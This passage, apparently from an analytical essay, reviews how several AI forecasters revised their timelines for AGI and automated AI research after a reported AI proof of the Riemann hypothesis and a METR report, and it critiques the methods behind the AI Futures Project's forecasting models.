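| Lifland, November | Median date for a superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |
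| Legg, late November | AGI by 2028 | 50% | 65% | None reported |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that matches human abilities across the board, though everyone defines it differently.

Greenblatt's change implies a likelihood ratio of about 2, since his odds went from 15/85 to 26/74. He describes his new figure as a bit below 30% and gives 26% in a footnote. That figure is for full automation, where losing all its human AI researchers would slow a company's work by only about 5%. In the same footnote, he puts 30% on a weaker milestone, *parity*, where a company would do better to lose all those researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. His median date for parity was still early 2031, partly because he thought AI was at least several years from using expensive experiments as efficiently as the best human researchers. He called all these estimates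 unstable, and he made them before AI had solved any of the year's famous problems.

Greenblatt also warned against counting the same evidence twice. More useful AI speeds up AI research, but his earlier forecast already assumed that progress would speed up as automation got closer. He could therefore treat the new models as a sign that automation was closer than he had thought, but not count the speedup as a separate reason. Someone who revises a forecast after the Riemann proof and again after METR's report risks a similar mistake, because both reflect better models.

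Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is the only forecaster in the table who changed his forecast after the Riemann proof. He had long held to 50% and was still "comfortable" with it in September, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia reports his rise to 65% in the context of November's scientific results, including the Riemann proof and new work on quantum gravity, but quotes no explanation from him. His odds rose from 1 to about 1.86, an implied ratio of 1.9. It isn't safe to attribute that whole ratio to the proof, because the October release and METR's report also appeared between his two statements.

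Legg is also forecasting "minimal AGI", not automated AI research. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains that he means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He reserves new scientific theories for full AGI, which he expected three to six years later. Most people can't prove the Riemann hypothesis, so an AI proof of it would be odd evidence for minimal AGI. Minimal AGI might also be unable to run an AI company's research, since most people can't.

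Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January that current AI systems were nowhere near AGI, however many Erdős problems they solved (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). He wanted to see AI come up with a theory like general relativity or a breakthrough conjecture, which he considers much harder than solving one. At the time he expected AGI in five to ten years. A few months later he said 2030, plus or minus a year.

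By October, Hassabis had moved his forecast for human-level AI to 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports the change and attributes his growing confidence partly to AI agents. In April he still named continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved problems. He has also admitted that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and economists take AI more seriously, so his public dates may not be exactly what he believes. Marcus prefers Hassabis's January view and doesn't expect AGI this decade.

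Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, does cite the Riemann proof as evidence that AI research can be automated. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes his post. He writes that when AI did very well in a school mathematics competition in late 2024, it exceeded the raw intelligence needed for everyday engineering and business. He says it has now exceeded what nearly every major field needs, so models will clearly be able to automate all of AI research. In his view, AI still needed knowledge and context in each field, but a lack of raw intelligence wasn't holding it back.

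Wang's example weakens his argument. If AI had enough raw intelligence for everyday business by late 2024, the two years since have shown that a business requires much more than that. The need for knowledge, context and judgment could also delay the automation of AI research, and the proof doesn't show for how long. Wang gives no probability, so we can't tell what ratio he has in mind, but it must be large.

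The biggest recent revision came on 10 November, ten days before the Riemann proof. Everyone involved in the AI Futures Project's update forecast that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

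thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He also thinks that anyone who needed METR's report to update had ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. There is something to this, but the companies' statements came from interested parties. METR's report was worth more to a forecaster because outsiders had examined the records.

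These forecasts mostly assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and the proof could make that assumption less likely to hold. Within days of the announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry-wide cap on AI development. If the proof frightens people into adopting such a cap, full automation could come later, even though the proof is evidence that AI is more capable than they thought.

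### Forecasting models that leave out mathematics

The AI Futures Project's calculations don't use solved mathematical problems. Its original model predicted when an *automated coder* would arrive, meaning AI that a company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. The main input was METR's *time horizon*, the length of coding task, measured by how long it takes humans, that AI can complete at a given success rate. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

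Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the method has huge weaknesses. Nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree strongly about whether the horizon will keep doubling at a steady rate or double faster and faster. Lifland and his coauthors therefore added two other inputs in August, the revenue of AI companies and *coding uplift* (how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers).

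The preferred measure in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* is coding uplift, and the forecast assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Suppose uplift is 2 today, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and uplift minus one doubles every six months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or a little over two years. The 20 and the six months are invented, but the 2 is Kokotajlo's estimate for the present. The evidence for that estimate varies widely. The update cites a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, a private estimate of 1.7 from Greenblatt for research labour, and an Anthropic survey that averaged 4. In the same example, an automated coder would arrive in 16 months if uplift were 4 today, and in almost four and a half years if it were 1.04.

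In November, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that researchers report themselves | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research output per point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 |
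| Run the full model and keep only futures with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November | February 2027 |

The last method is another form of the odds rule. The model generates many possible futures, and the forecasters discard those that don't match what METR observed. Because the model gave the observation such a low probability, the few futures that remain may be unusual in other ways. When Lifland and colleagues also required an acceleration of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later. METR's plausible range for the overall acceleration starts at 1.3 times. At that low end, AI's part would be only about 1.24 times, which is much less surprising.

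Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than it would be if their data came from separate sources. The full model could also be wrong in ways that none of these methods would show. Lifland and colleagues investigated why it failed to predict the acceleration but couldn't reach a strong conclusion.

I think it is reasonable for such models to leave out mathematics. Coding uplift measures help with the work being forecast, whereas using a proof as evidence requires a further assumption that mathematical ability transfers to that work. Extrapolation also requires a number that grows over time, but solved problems have no natural scale, and nobody can say how many Erdős problems equal one Riemann hypothesis. Since new models tend to improve at coding and mathematics together, including both would count much of the same progress twice.

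Omitting these results leaves out evidence about research taste, where the usual inputs are weakest. The date of a superhuman AI researcher depends heavily on taste, which is much harder to measure than coding speed. A proof like the unit distance disproof, which a model found without a checker to guide it, is at least some evidence that models are getting better at judging which ideas to pursue. A modeller could include it as a small adjustment to the estimate of taste. Measuring a trend would require several generations of models to attempt the same unsolved problems with the same budget, as in FrontierMath Erdős. In that benchmark's single-attempt comparison, four of the five models solved nothing, so the results don't yet show a trend to extrapolate.
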